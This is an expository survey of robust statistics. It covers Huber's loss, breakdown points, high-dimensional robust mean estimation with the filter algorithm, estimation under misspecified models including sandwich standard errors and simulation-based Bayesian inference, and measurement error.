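Huber's 1964 paper, *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, introduced estimators that lie between the mean and the median. Each minimises the sum of a loss ρ over the distances r between the records and the estimate:

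ρ(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ k, and ρ(r) = k|r| − k²/2 otherwise.

This is now called the Huber loss, and networks that predict numbers can use it too. Close to the estimate it equals the squared loss, which leads to the mean. Further out it rises in a straight line, like the absolute loss, which leads to the median. A record's pull on the estimate is the slope of the loss. With the Huber loss, the pull grows with distance up to k and then stays at k. If k is 1.4, a record at a distance of 20 from the estimate has the same pull as one at a distance of 2.

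Huber derived this loss from a game between an analyst and an adversary. The analyst chooses a loss function. The adversary chooses the distribution of the wrong records, which must be symmetric about the true centre so that it cannot bias the estimate. The analyst wants the variance of the estimate to be small and the adversary wants it to be large. The game has a solution from which neither side gains by departing alone. The adversary makes the observed distribution look normal in the middle, with tails beyond k that fall off exponentially and are therefore heavier than normal ones. The analyst's best reply is to fit that distribution by maximum likelihood, which amounts to minimising the Huber loss. The contamination fraction determines k through

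1/(1 − ε) = 2Φ(k) − 1 + 2φ(k)/k,

where φ is the standard normal density. For ε of 1, 5 and 10 per cent, k is about 1.95, 1.40 and 1.14. The more contamination the analyst expects, the closer the estimator comes to the median.

| Estimator | Variance × n on clean data | Highest variance × n with 5% symmetric contamination | Error if 5% of records equal 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | unlimited | 1.0 |
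| Huber's, with k = 1.4 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 0.088 |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.74 | 0.066 |

Huber's estimator has only 5 per cent more variance than the mean on clean data, and its variance stays bounded under symmetric contamination. The last column shows that the median does slightly better than Huber's estimator when all the wrong records lie on one side. Both have a breakdown point of 1/2. Huber (1984) showed in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* that this holds for every M-estimator in which a record's pull on the estimate is bounded and never decreases with distance.

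The cut-off k is in units of the standard deviation of the clean data, which the analyst must usually estimate too, using a robust method such as the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data). In regression, a record's pull is the capped term multiplied by its covariates, as Loh's slides show. Because a wrong covariate can be arbitrarily large, the Huber loss limits the harm from a wrong response but not from a wrong covariate.

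### When half of the records are wrong

An estimator of the centre is translation equivariant if adding a constant to every record adds the same constant to the estimate. The mean, the median and Huber's estimator are all translation equivariant, and no such estimator can have a breakdown point above 1/2 in large samples. Suppose we have six clean records and add a million to the last three to get a sample U. We then subtract a million from every record in U to get V, in which the last three records are back at their clean values and the first three are a million too low. U and V each differ from the clean sample in half of the records. But their estimates differ by a million, so at least one of them is half a million or more from the estimate for the clean sample. The same argument works for any number in place of a million, so changing half of the records can move the estimate arbitrarily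 far.

An estimator that isn't equivariant can exceed this limit. An estimator of average adult height that never returns less than 1 metre or more than 3 has a breakdown point of 1, in the sense that no data can push its answer outside that range, but the answer can still be unacceptably wrong. Davies and Gather conclude that comparing breakdown points seems useful only among equivariant estimators, and that even there the link between equivariance and the limit is fragile. If one of the shifted records in U also moves by a hundredth, its two halves no longer match exactly, and there is an equivariant estimator that doesn't break down on this sample.

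The thresholds for general and additive contamination imply that no estimator can recover the mean when ε is 1/2 or more. The analyst can still use list-decodable estimation, which returns several candidate means. If only a fifth of the records are clean and the data form five equal clusters, far apart, any cluster might be the clean one, so the list must contain at least five means.

Bahng and Zhang point out that this also helps when no data are corrupt. If the data come from a mixture of k equally large groups, the analyst can treat any one group as clean and the others as contamination. The guarantee holds whichever group is treated as clean, so the list must contain a good estimate of every group's mean. Assigning individual records to their groups also requires the means to be far enough apart.

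### Two limits on estimating a mean

For normal data with a known standard deviation of 1, the smallest error that any estimator can guarantee is about 1.25ε when ε is small. Additive contamination can make two clean distributions look alike if their total variation distance is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is 0.0526 for ε = 0.05. Two normal distributions are that far apart when their means differ by 0.132. If the data fit both, any single estimate will be at least 0.066 from one of the two means. The median's maximum bias equals this bound, so no other estimator can guarantee a smaller error.

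If the analyst knows only that the variance is at most σ², the limit rises to the order of σ√ε. The upper half of this result rests on a short argument about two distributions that have variance at most σ² and total variation distance δ. Draw Z from one and Y from the other with the coupling that makes them differ as rarely as possible, with probability δ. Let Δ be the difference between the two means. Only the pairs that differ contribute to Δ, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

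Δ² ≤ δ · E[(Z − Y)²] ≤ δ(4σ² + Δ²),

so Δ is at most 2σ√(δ/(1 − δ)). The analyst can therefore search for any dataset that agrees with the observed one in all but a share ε of the records and whose variance is at most σ². At least one exists, because the clean sample qualifies (apart from chance variation). Whichever one the analyst finds, it differs from the clean sample in at most a share 2ε of the records, so its mean is within the order of σ√ε of the right one.

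The matching lower bound comes from the pair of distributions in the first section, one that always gives 0 and one that gives 1/√ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise. At ε = 0.05, the nonzero value is 4.47 and the two means are 0 and 0.224. Any estimate misses one of these means by at least 0.112, compared with 0.066 for normal data. When contamination drops from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the limit for normal data falls by a factor of 100, but the limit for bounded variance falls only by a factor of 10.

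When the analyst knows only the variance, a trimmed mean works better than the median, because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean even in clean data. The Washington lecture analyses a trimmed mean that discards the highest and lowest 2ε of the records and averages the rest. Few clean records lie more than about σ/√ε from the mean, so every record left after trimming, clean or wrong, lies within about that distance. The remaining wrong records make up at most about a fraction ε of the data, so together they can shift the average by about ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε.

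Stronger assumptions about the tails give results between the two limits. If the average k-th power of the distance from the mean is bounded, the error is on the order of σε^(1 − 1/k), which is σ√ε for k = 2 and σε^(3/4) for k = 4.

### Heavy tails without any wrong records

Some clean distributions, such as those of incomes or insurance claims, produce extreme values more often than the normal distribution does. These values look like contamination, but they are correct and count towards the mean. The error they cause tends to zero as the sample grows, whereas the error from a fixed share of wrong records does not.

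Heavy tails can nevertheless make the sample mean unreliable. The average of 10,000 normal records misses the true mean by more than about 0.04σ in only one sample in 10,000. If the analyst knows only the variance, the best guarantee for the sample mean at the same level of confidence is an error of at most σ, which is 25 times as large. To compute the median of means instead, the analyst splits the records into groups at random, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. This estimate is far off only if about half of the group averages are. With the 74 groups that Loh's slides recommend in this case, the guaranteed bound on the error falls to 0.17σ.

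The median of means also resists contamination, because each wrong record can spoil only one group. If 500 of the 10,000 records are wrong, the analyst needs well over 1,000 groups so that most groups contain no wrong records. Kamath (2024) explains in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* that the estimator's error grows with the square root of the number of groups. The error is of order √ε because the analyst must use more groups than there are wrong records.

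The trimmed mean also handles both problems. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, proved that it is optimal up to a constant factor for a single variable, even if an adversary chooses the wrong records and the clean distribution has infinite variance. They know of no other estimator with this property. It removes

⌊εn⌋ + ⌈ln(4/α)⌉

records from each end, where α is the acceptable probability of failure. For 10,000 records, 5 per cent contamination and a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, that means 511 from each end, of which only 11 are there because of chance and heavy tails. The analyst has to know ε, or a limit on it, to apply the formula. Oliveira and colleagues leave open whether an estimator could do as well without it.

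### Why distance is a poor guide in many dimensions

Most modern datasets have many variables, so outliers can go undetected in ways that aren't possible with a single variable. Suppose each record has 100 variables, which in clean data are independent and standard normal. A clean record's squared length is the sum of 100 squares that average 1, so its length is close to √100 = 10, and about 95 per cent of clean records have lengths between 8.6 and 11.4.

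An adversary now makes 5 per cent of the records equal to (1, 1, …, 1). Each value is only one standard deviation from its mean, so none looks odd. Each record is 10 units from the true mean, about as far as the clean records are. But the corrupted records all lie in the same direction, so they move the sample mean by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 in that direction. The clean records lie in all directions, so their contributions cancel.

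Discarding the records furthest from the sample mean would make the estimate worse. The sample mean has moved towards the wrong records, which are now 9.5 units from it, while a typical clean record is about 10 units away, so the rule would remove clean records first.

The coordinatewise median, which takes the median of each variable separately, has an even larger error than the mean in this example. Each of the 100 medians moves by 0.066, so the combined error is √100 × 0.066 = 0.66. If the wrong records were much further out, the mean's error would grow but the coordinatewise median's would not. However, the coordinatewise median's error can grow in proportion to ε√d, where d is the number of variables, so with 10,000 variables the same 5 per cent of wrong records could cause an error of 6.6. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all records, has the same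 weakness, and its error in the example is about 0.53.

Tukey's generalisation of the median avoids this. A point's depth is the smallest share of records on one side of any flat boundary through it, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. The Tukey median has to be central in every direction at once, so an adversary gains nothing by spreading a shift over many variables. For normal data, its error is of the order ε + √(d/n), the best possible. According to a bound in Loh's slides, 5 per cent contamination can shift it by at most 0.25 in a very large sample, whatever the number of variables.

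The Tukey median takes far too long to compute. Loh gives a running time of order n^(d − 1), which is n⁹⁹ in the example. Kamath adds that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast exact method for the general case is very unlikely to exist.

### The filter algorithm

The wrong records in the example have an ordinary length, but they increase the variance in their common direction. Along that direction the clean 95 per cent have variance 1 and mean 0, and the other 5 per cent all lie at 10. The variance of the mixture is

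0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 5.7.

In every direction perpendicular to it, the variance is 0.95. A computer can quickly find the direction with the largest variance, which is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix (a table of how the variables vary, alone and in pairs). The filter algorithm uses this direction to find wrong records. It works as follows on 100,000 records, 5,000 of which are wrong.

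1. It computes the sample mean, which is off by 0.5, and finds the direction of largest variance, which is the direction of the wrong records.
2. It compares that variance with a limit slightly above 1, of the form 1 + Cε ln(1/ε). With C = 2 the limit is 1.3. Since 5.7 is larger, some records must be wrong.
3. It projects every record onto that direction, which reduces the problem to a single variable. Measured from the sample mean, the wrong records lie at 9.5 and most clean ones between −2.5 and 1.5.
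4. It looks for a distance beyond which there are many more records than a normal distribution allows. At a distance of 5, it should find fewer than one record in a million, but it finds 5 per cent of them.
5. It removes everything beyond that distance, which here means all 5,000 wrong records and probably no clean ones.
6. It starts again with the remaining records. The largest variance is now about 1.07, the excess being due to chance, so the algorithm stops and returns their mean, which is off by only about 0.03.

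A cleverer adversary would place the wrong records closer to the clean ones. If the wrong records lie at distance r in one direction and look like clean records in all others, they shift the mean by about εr and add about εr² to the variance. The adversary must keep r below about √(τ/ε) to stay within an excess variance of τ, which limits the shift to at most about √(ετ). For example, wrong records at a distance of 2 shift the mean by only 0.1, and the filter leaves them in because they raise the variance only to about 1.15.

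This calculation also explains the general guarantees. For normal data τ is of the order ε ln(1/ε), and the error is of the order

ε√(ln(1/ε)) + √(d/n).

If the analyst knows only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction, the true variance may be well below 1, and wrong records can add to it without exceeding the bound. Then τ is of order 1, and the error is of order √ε + √(d/n), which again matches the limit for a single variable.

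The full proof uses a property called stability to account for the clean records that the adversary deletes or the filter removes by mistake. A clean dataset is stable if every subset containing at least a fraction 1 − ε of its records has nearly the right mean and nearly the right variance in every direction. According to Kamath's survey, a sample of the order of d/ε² records from a normal distribution is very likely to be stable. In the example, that is 40,000 records, ignoring constant factors. If a dataset was stable before contamination and its largest variance in any direction is now close to 1, its mean must be close to the true one. If that variance is too large, the filter can choose its cut in each round so that it removes more wrong records than clean ones.

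The filter needs the variance of the clean data as an input. When that variance is unknown, the analyst must also estimate the covariance matrix robustly, which involves checking fourth powers of the data instead of squares. For normal data this can be done in reasonable time, but the number of records must grow with d² instead of d.

### The breakthrough of 2016

| Method | Error in the example with 100 variables | Largest error for normal data with unlimited records | Computation |
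|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | unlimited | fast |
| Coordinatewise median | 0.66 | order ε√d | fast |
| Tukey median | at most 0.25 | order ε | infeasible for many variables |
| Filter | close to 0 | order ε√(ln(1/ε)) | fast |

Until 2016, every known method either took exponentially longer as the number of variables grew or had an error that grew with that number. Huber complained in 1997 that recently proposed methods seemed unable to handle even a regression problem with 2,000 records and 50 variables. Two groups then independently solved the problem with fast algorithms. The algorithm by Lai, Rao and Vempala has an error of order ε√(ln d), which hardly depends on the number of variables, d. Diakonikolas, Kamath and four colleagues found one whose error from contamination does not depend on d at all. Researchers have since extended the approach to regression and clustering, and a defence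 called spectral signatures uses it to look for planted records in a network's training data.

Sources differ on whether the filter's error guarantee includes a factor of √(ln(1/ε)). Bahng and Zhang give an error of order ε for a fast algorithm on normal data, which would match the Tukey median. Kamath includes the factor and cites evidence that fast algorithms cannot avoid it under strong contamination. Kamath's bound is safer to rely on, and the difference is small in practice, since the factor is 1.7 at 5 per cent contamination and 2.6 at 0.1 per cent.

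### How much the answer changes

All of these guarantees compare the estimate from contaminated data with the truth. *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (Iverson, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) instead compares that estimate with the one the same method would have given on the clean sample, and calls the largest possible difference the empirical sensitivity. This difference can be much smaller than the usual guarantees imply. For example, if somebody alters one of 10,000 records drawn from a normal distribution, the median changes by only about 0.0001, but the usual guarantee allows a change of about 0.01 because the median may be that far from the truth both before and after the alteration.

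With many variables, such small changes are not always possible. Iverson and colleagues proved that any estimator that is about as accurate as the mean on clean normal data must have an empirical sensitivity of at least the order of

ε + √(εd/n).

The second term arises even without an adversary. If we replace a share ε of the records with fresh clean ones, the estimate from any estimator that uses the data efficiently has to change. This term is the larger one when there are fewer altered records than variables (ε < d/n). With 100 variables and 100,000 records, a single altered record can move any such estimate by about 0.0001, which is ten times ε. An estimator based on other work from 2026 achieves the bound up to logarithmic factors, but it is too slow for practical use, and the fast version has a weaker guarantee.

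## When the assumed model is wrong

An analyst who fits a normal distribution to a set of measurements assumes that some normal distribution produced them. Statisticians call the assumed set of distributions a family, or a model, and the model is misspecified if it does not contain the distribution that produced the data. Sometimes one member of the family describes nearly all of the records, but a few behave differently. In other cases every record is sound, but the family has the wrong shape, as when somebody fits a straight line to a curve. The robust estimators described so far help with the first problem but not the second.

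### Close to the right family

Suppose the records come from a distribution P outside the assumed family, and D is the member of the family nearest to P in total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities they give any event). If that distance is at most ε, general contamination of D could have produced P, even though nobody corrupted the data. Bahng and Zhang call this kind of model error the original statistical motivation for studying contamination, and they show that an estimator that resists strong contamination can handle it.

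This follows from the coupling argument that compared general with strong contamination. An adversary who started with a sample from D could have produced the analyst's data by replacing the records that differ between the coupled samples. In a large sample of n records, the adversary would almost never have to replace more than 2εn, so an estimator that tolerates strong contamination of 2ε will almost always succeed on data from P.

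A robust estimator succeeds here if it estimates D accurately, rather than P. If the family describes the incomes of all but the richest 5 per cent of a town, the estimator recovers the mean of the distribution that fits the other 95 per cent. A tax office that wants the mean income of the whole town needs the mean of P, which may be much higher.

### What maximum likelihood estimates

The most common way to fit a model is maximum likelihood. The analyst chooses the parameter θ that gives the records the highest average log density,

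(1/n) Σ log fθ(xᵢ).

As n grows, this approaches the mean of log fθ(X) when X has distribution P. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between P, with density p, and the fitted distribution is

KL(P, fθ) = ∫ p(x) log(p(x)/fθ(x)) dx.

The log p(x) term in the integral does not depend on θ, so maximising the mean log density also minimises the divergence. Maximum likelihood therefore estimates θ*, the parameter of the family member closest to P by this measure, even if the family does not contain P. Statisticians call θ* the pseudo-true value. Peter Huber in 1967 and the econometrician Halbert White in 1982 developed the theory of maximum likelihood when the model is wrong.

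The nearest member can be a surprisingly poor description of the data. Suppose 95 per cent of the records come from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and 5 per cent come from N(0, 100). A normal distribution fitted by maximum likelihood takes on the mean and variance of the data, so its variance is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95.

In total variation, the data are about 0.04 from N(0, 1) but about 0.39 from the fitted distribution. Under the fit, 32 per cent of records should lie between −1 and 1, but 65 per cent do.

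The cause is the logarithm, which becomes very negative for records that a distribution makes almost impossible. A record at 20 has a log density of −201 under N(0, 1) and −35 under N(0, 5.95). A record at 0 has a higher log density under N(0, 1), but only by 0.9, so one record at 20 outweighs about 185 records at 0.

### The sandwich formula

A wrong model also invalidates the usual standard errors, which measure how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample. Geyer (2013), in *The Sandwich Estimator*, derives the correction from the slope of the log density. Let s(x) be the derivative of log fθ(x) with respect to θ, taken at θ*. Its mean is zero, because θ* maximises the mean log density. Let V be the variance of s(x), and let J be the curvature of the mean log density at its peak (minus its second derivative). A straight-line approximation gives

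θ̂ − θ* ≈ (average of s(xᵢ))/J,

so the estimate θ̂ has a variance of about V/(nJ²). If the model is correct, V equals J and the formula simplifies to the usual 1/(nJ). If the model is wrong, the two generally differ. With several parameters, V and J are matrices and the variance is J⁻¹VJ⁻¹/n, with V between two copies of J⁻¹ like the filling of a sandwich.

For the fitted variance of 5.95 and a sample of 10,000 records, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.08 and a 95 per cent interval from 5.8 to 6.1. The sandwich formula gives a standard error of 0.38 and an interval from 5.2 to 6.7, which correctly describes the uncertainty about 5.95. But the sandwich formula does not change the quantity being estimated, so both intervals lie far above 1, the variance of the distribution that fits nearly all of the data.

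The correction also needs a large sample. In *Models as Approximations*, Buja and colleagues (2019) note that its justification is only asymptotic, though the correction requires much weaker assumptions than the usual formula does. In one of Geyer's examples with a small dataset, the 95 per cent interval for a scale parameter, which must be positive, runs from −0.03 to 1.96.

The statistician David Freedman raised a more basic objection in *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2012). He argued that if the model is nearly correct, so are the usual standard errors, and the correction is unlikely to help much. If the model is badly wrong, he considered the parameter itself "meaningless—except perhaps as descriptive statistics". The objection is strongest when somebody interprets the parameter as a cause or a law. A best-fitting line can still be a useful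 summary, provided the reader knows which inputs it summarises.

### Sound records, wrong shape

Suppose y is exactly x², the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an analyst fits a straight line by least squares. The slope is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x, which is (1/12)/(1/12) = 1. The line must also pass through the means, 1/2 and 1/3, so it is

y = x − 1/6.

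Between 0 and 1, this line accounts for 94 per cent of the variance of y and is never off by more than 1/6. At x = 2, however, it predicts 1.83, while the true value is 4. Steinhardt describes this as the typical failure of a model that is too simple, which underfits the data and gives biased extrapolations. A more complex model, such as a large network, can follow the curve where there are data, but its predictions elsewhere may vary widely depending on the training sample.

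The best line depends on the range the data come from, and more data from the same range will not change it. If the inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, the best line is 3x − 13/6, with a slope of 3 instead of 1. Two laboratories could therefore study the same relation, make no errors and report slopes that differ by a factor of three, although they would have agreed if both had fitted a quadratic.

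Treating the badly fitting records as outliers makes things worse. Suppose the analyst discards every record more than 1/12 from the first line. This removes 18 per cent of the data, all of it near 0 and 1, where the curve is furthest from the line. The remaining records look more linear than the full dataset, but the prediction at x = 2 is no better.

### Choosing a distance

An analyst can choose another distance d and find the member of the family that minimises d(P, fθ), instead of maximising the likelihood. David Donoho and Richard Liu studied this approach, called minimum distance estimation, in 1988. With total variation, its robustness follows from the triangle inequality. If some member D lies within ε of P, the nearest member F does too, so D and F are at most 2ε apart. In the example with a fitted variance of 5.95, N(0, 1) is about 0.04 from the data, so the nearest normal distribution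 is at most about 0.08 from N(0, 1) and its variance is between about 0.7 and 1.4.

The choice of distance determines which departures from the model count as small. The table compares N(0, 1) with three altered versions of it. The Wasserstein distance is the minimum average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other.

| Change to the data | Total variation | Wasserstein | Kullback–Leibler |
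|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of records come from N(20, 1) instead | 0.05 | 1.0 | 9.8 |
| Every record is 0.1 too high | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Every record is rounded to the nearest 0.1 | 1 | 0.025 | infinite |

A few distant records add little to the total variation distance, but rounding the data makes it as large as possible, because the rounded values have probability 1 in the data and probability 0 under every normal distribution. Rounding adds almost nothing to the Wasserstein distance, which depends mostly on the distant records. An analyst concerned about both kinds of corruption needs a distance that stays small under both.

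The same difficulty arises with any finite sample, since a list of 1,000 numbers is also at total variation distance 1 from every normal distribution. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2019), in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, avoid it either by weakening the distance so that it compares only some events, or by enlarging the set of distributions the analyst searches. A weaker distance might, for example, compare only the probabilities of falling below each threshold.

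Zhu and colleagues also define the target of regression as the best linear predictor under the clean distribution, so the true relation need not be a straight line. Suppose that the residuals from this predictor have a fourth moment of at most σ⁴, and that in every direction the covariates' fourth moment is at most κ⁴ times the square of their second moment. Then, even if the observed data are ε away from clean in total variation, some estimator has an expected squared error that exceeds the best line's by at most the order of κ²σ²ε. For y = x² with some wrong records, this means recovering a line that predicts nearly as well as x − 1/6 on clean data between 0 and 1. The guarantee does not cover predictions at x = 2, which is outside that range. Zhu and colleagues did not try to make their estimators fast to compute, so the result concerns what is possible in principle.

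### Bayesian inference with a wrong model

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior distribution, which expresses what is plausible before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the likelihood to get the posterior distribution. With enough data, the likelihood outweighs the prior, and under fairly general conditions the posterior concentrates on the true parameter if the model is correct and on the pseudo-true value θ* if it is wrong. Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, point out that θ* may be of no practical interest, particularly when the data contain outliers. The posterior's width can also be wrong, so that its 95 per cent intervals contain θ* too often or not often enough.

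A popular remedy is to temper the likelihood by raising it to a power w below 1:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihoodʷ.

Each record then counts as only a fraction w of a record. The SafeBayes method chooses w from the data. Tempering is also justified because it can approximate the coarsened posterior, for which the analyst assumes only that the observed data are close to data from the model.

Kelly and colleagues report the objection that tempering changes the scale of the posterior but not its mode or overall shape. In the normal example, with 10,000 records and a flat prior, the posterior for the variance is centred near 5.95 with a standard deviation of about 0.08. Setting w = 0.1 raises the standard deviation to about 0.27 without moving the centre. Tempering can thus reduce overconfidence, but it does not make the estimate more accurate. Researchers who tried it on likelihoods approximated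 from simulations found it ineffective or even harmful.

Changing the target requires a different loss. Generalised Bayesian inference replaces the log-likelihood with a loss function L chosen by the analyst:

posterior ∝ prior × exp(−w Σ L(xᵢ, θ)).

Setting L to the negative log-likelihood and w to 1 gives ordinary Bayesian inference. With a loss that grows more slowly for unlikely records, such as one derived from the density power divergence, the posterior can concentrate near N(0, 1) instead. But the analyst has to choose L and w, and w no longer has a natural value, because multiplying L by 10 has the same effect as multiplying w by 10.

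Alternatively, the analyst can condition on a few robust summaries of the data, such as the median, instead of on every record. This discards information, which helps if that information concerns features that the model gets wrong and the analyst does not care about.

### When the model is a simulator

In many sciences, researchers can simulate data from a model but cannot write down its likelihood, so they compare simulated data with real data, usually through summary statistics. The simplest method, approximate Bayesian computation, draws a parameter from the prior, simulates a dataset, and keeps the parameter if the simulated summaries are close enough to the observed ones.

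If no parameter reproduces the observed summaries, the answer depends on how the method measures the mismatch. Kelly and colleagues show this with a time series whose volatility changes. They fit a model in which each value is fresh noise plus θ times the previous noise. The summaries are the variance, which is 1 + θ² under the model, and the covariance between neighbouring values, which is θ. For the true process, these are about 0.0007 and 0, so no θ can match the variance. The sensible choice is θ = 0, which at least matches the covariance.

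Approximate Bayesian computation gave estimates near 0. A method that treats the summaries as normally distributed and scales each mismatch by their simulated variability gave a posterior with several peaks away from 0. The neural method that estimates the posterior directly did well, but the one that estimates the likelihood gave estimates at the edge of the allowed range. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the neural methods' behavior is hard to predict when the model is wrong.

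Estimating the posterior directly with a network is a form of amortized Bayesian inference. Researchers draw many parameters from the prior, simulate a dataset for each, and train a network to turn a dataset into a posterior distribution. Training takes a lot of computation, but the trained network then handles each new dataset almost instantly. All of its training data come from the simulator, so real data may be unlike anything it was trained on. Testing on more simulated data does not reveal this problem, because the test data come from the same simulator.

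### How robust are these networks?

Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx (2024), in *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models*, used tools from classical robust statistics to measure the sensitivity of such networks. They approximated the influence function by adding one false record to an otherwise representative dataset, varying its value and recording how far the estimate moved. They then replaced a growing share of the records with an extreme value to find the breakdown point.

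The first test was to estimate the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, using a standard normal prior. When one record is added to n others, the exact posterior mean moves by 1/(n + 2) for each unit of the added record's value, so adding a false record at 100 to 20 others moves it by about 4.5. The network's estimates moved almost exactly as much, and a single bad record was enough to cause breakdown. Here the fragility came from the assumed model, which the network had learned accurately.

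The second test used the drift diffusion model, which psychologists fit to the times people take to choose between two answers. The model assumes that evidence accumulates at an average speed, called the drift rate, until it reaches one of two boundaries. The reaction time also includes a non-decision time for perceiving the stimulus and moving the hand. The non-decision time cannot exceed the shortest reaction time, so one accidental early key press can distort its estimate. Wu and colleagues found that a single false time below one second lowered the estimated non-decision time and raised the estimated distance between the boundaries. Several very short times could make the estimated non-decision time negative, which is impossible for a real duration.

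To fix this, the researchers contaminated the simulated training data. Each record had a 10 per cent chance of coming from a different distribution, but the network still had to recover the parameters of the clean one. For the normal mean, the best contaminating distribution was a Cauchy, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The network learned to give moderate records their usual influence and to ignore extreme ones, much as Tukey's biweight, a classical robust estimator, does. For the reaction times, the researchers used the absolute values of Cauchy draws, paired with randomly guessed answers, and the breakdown point rose to about 25 per cent.

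The false records were all in one of two experimental conditions, so 25 per cent of that condition was only one in eight of all records. The researchers tried just two false values, 0.01 and 20 seconds, and an adversary might find more harmful ones. They also compared the average estimate over many datasets with the prior mean, so a network that ignored the data and returned the prior mean would have passed. They avoided this problem in the test of the normal mean by setting the true mean to 3 and the prior mean to 0.

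The extra robustness made the estimates less precise on clean data. Wu and colleagues measured the loss of efficiency by comparing posterior variances. It was 9 per cent for the normal mean, where accuracy hardly changed, and up to 43 per cent for the reaction-time model, where accuracy fell by 12 to 24 per cent, depending on the parameter. Training with false times spread evenly between 0 and 20 seconds led to smaller losses, but the network resisted very short times less well. Before training, a researcher therefore needs some idea of which errors to expect.

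Wu and colleagues also applied both networks to real data from three people who judged whether images were bright or dark. The data included about 4,000 trials in which participants were told to be fast and about as many in which they were told to be accurate. For two participants, the standard network's estimates for the fast trials changed noticeably when the researchers removed response times below 0.2 or above 2.5 seconds. The robust network gave similar estimates either way. Its estimates also showed the expected pattern of boundaries being closer together when people hurry, which the standard network's estimates did not show on the raw data. Because the participants' true parameters are unknown, these results suggest that the robust network's estimates are plausible but can't establish their accuracy.

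Other methods model the mismatch explicitly. One treats each observed summary as a simulated one plus an error that is usually tiny but occasionally large. Another trains the network to choose summaries that are informative and similar in simulated and real data. Increasing the weight on similarity, λ, improves robustness but loses some precision.

### Testing whether the model fits

The simplest test is to look at the residuals, the differences between the observed and fitted values. For the line x − 1/6, they average zero, but they are positive near 0 and 1 and negative in between. If the true relationship were a line with random noise, the residuals would show no such pattern. The fitted line still explains 94 per cent of the variance, so a single score for the whole fit can hide the problem.

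A predictive check compares the data with new data simulated from the fitted model. It is useful only if the analyst chooses a feature that the fit does not match automatically. For the normal distribution with variance 5.95, the simulated and observed variances agree, although the model is badly wrong. The error is visible in the share of records more than 10 from zero, which is about 4 in 100,000 under the model and about 1,600 in 100,000 in the data.

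An analyst with a simulator can check whether any parameter value reproduces the observed summaries. If the smallest achievable distance between the expected simulated summaries and the observed ones is above zero, the model is incompatible with them. In practice, chance also produces some distance, so a formal test has to account for it. One such test uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar records are within each of two samples with how similar they are between the samples. The test simulates from the model to estimate how large a discrepancy chance can produce. Another approach is to train a classifier to tell simulated data from real data. If it succeeds much more often than chance, the simulator fails to reproduce some feature of the real data.

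These tests can show that a model is wrong without showing where. Kelly and colleagues describe a method that helps locate the problem by adding an adjustment to each summary, with a prior concentrated near zero. The adjustment's posterior stays close to its prior if the model can reproduce the summary, and otherwise moves away to make up the difference. In the time-series example, the adjustment for the variance should move and the one for the covariance should not, which would show the researcher which part of the model needs work.

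A predictive check can also fail because the posterior was computed poorly, even though the model is sound, so the check is worth repeating on simulated data with known parameters. A passed check covers only the features and the range of inputs that the analyst examined. If measurement noise hides the curve between 0 and 1, the line x − 1/6 may pass every check there and still predict less than half the true value at x = 2.

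## Errors made when the data are recorded

Nutrition researchers want to know how much salt or fibre people usually eat, but they often have only a diary covering a few days. People forget snacks, misjudge portions or happen to eat differently that week, so almost every entry is somewhat wrong. The median and the filter algorithm depend on a majority of correct records, which a set of diaries doesn't have. To correct for the errors, an analyst needs to know something about how they arise.

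### Classical and Berkson error

Let x be the true value of a variable, w the recorded value and u an error that averages zero. Under classical error,

w = x + u, with u independent of x.

A single blood pressure reading is an example, because it varies around the person's usual pressure. Under Berkson error,

x = w + u, with u independent of w.

*Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* gives the example of several islands contaminated by a nuclear accident. If researchers assign each inhabitant the average dose for their island, the true doses vary around that average.

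The error is independent of a different quantity in each equation, so the second is not a rearrangement of the first. Recorded values are more spread out than the true ones under classical error and less spread out under Berkson error. A technician who reads a thermometer makes classical errors, while one who sets an oven to 60 degrees and writes down "60" makes Berkson errors. Both kinds can occur in one dataset. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes a study of radon in which some people had individual measurements with classical error, and those with missing measurements were assigned the average for their area.

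### Why slopes shrink

Suppose that y = βx + noise, and that an analyst who has only w fits a line to y and w by least squares. The slope of that line is the covariance of w and y divided by the variance of w. A classical error is unrelated to y, so it leaves the covariance at β var(x), but it increases the variance to var(x) + var(u). The slope is therefore λβ, where

λ = var(x)/(var(x) + var(u)).

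Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. If the true slope is 2, var(x) is 4 and var(u) is 1, then λ is 0.8 and the fitted slope is 1.6. People with high recorded values tend to have positive errors, so somebody recorded as 1 unit above average has a true value only about 0.8 above it, and their y is 1.6 above average instead of 2.

Collecting more records does not remove the bias and only makes the analyst more confident in the wrong slope. If the noise in y has variance 1, a typical 95 per cent interval for the slope runs from 1.42 to 1.78 with 100 records and from 1.58 to 1.62 with 10,000. A simulation in *Generalized measurement error* roughly agrees with the formula. With variances of 9 and 4, λ is 0.69, and the estimated slope fell from 4.98 to 3.21, about one standard error below the predicted 3.45.

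Classical error in y is less harmful, because it only adds to the existing noise. The estimated slope stays right on average but becomes less precise.

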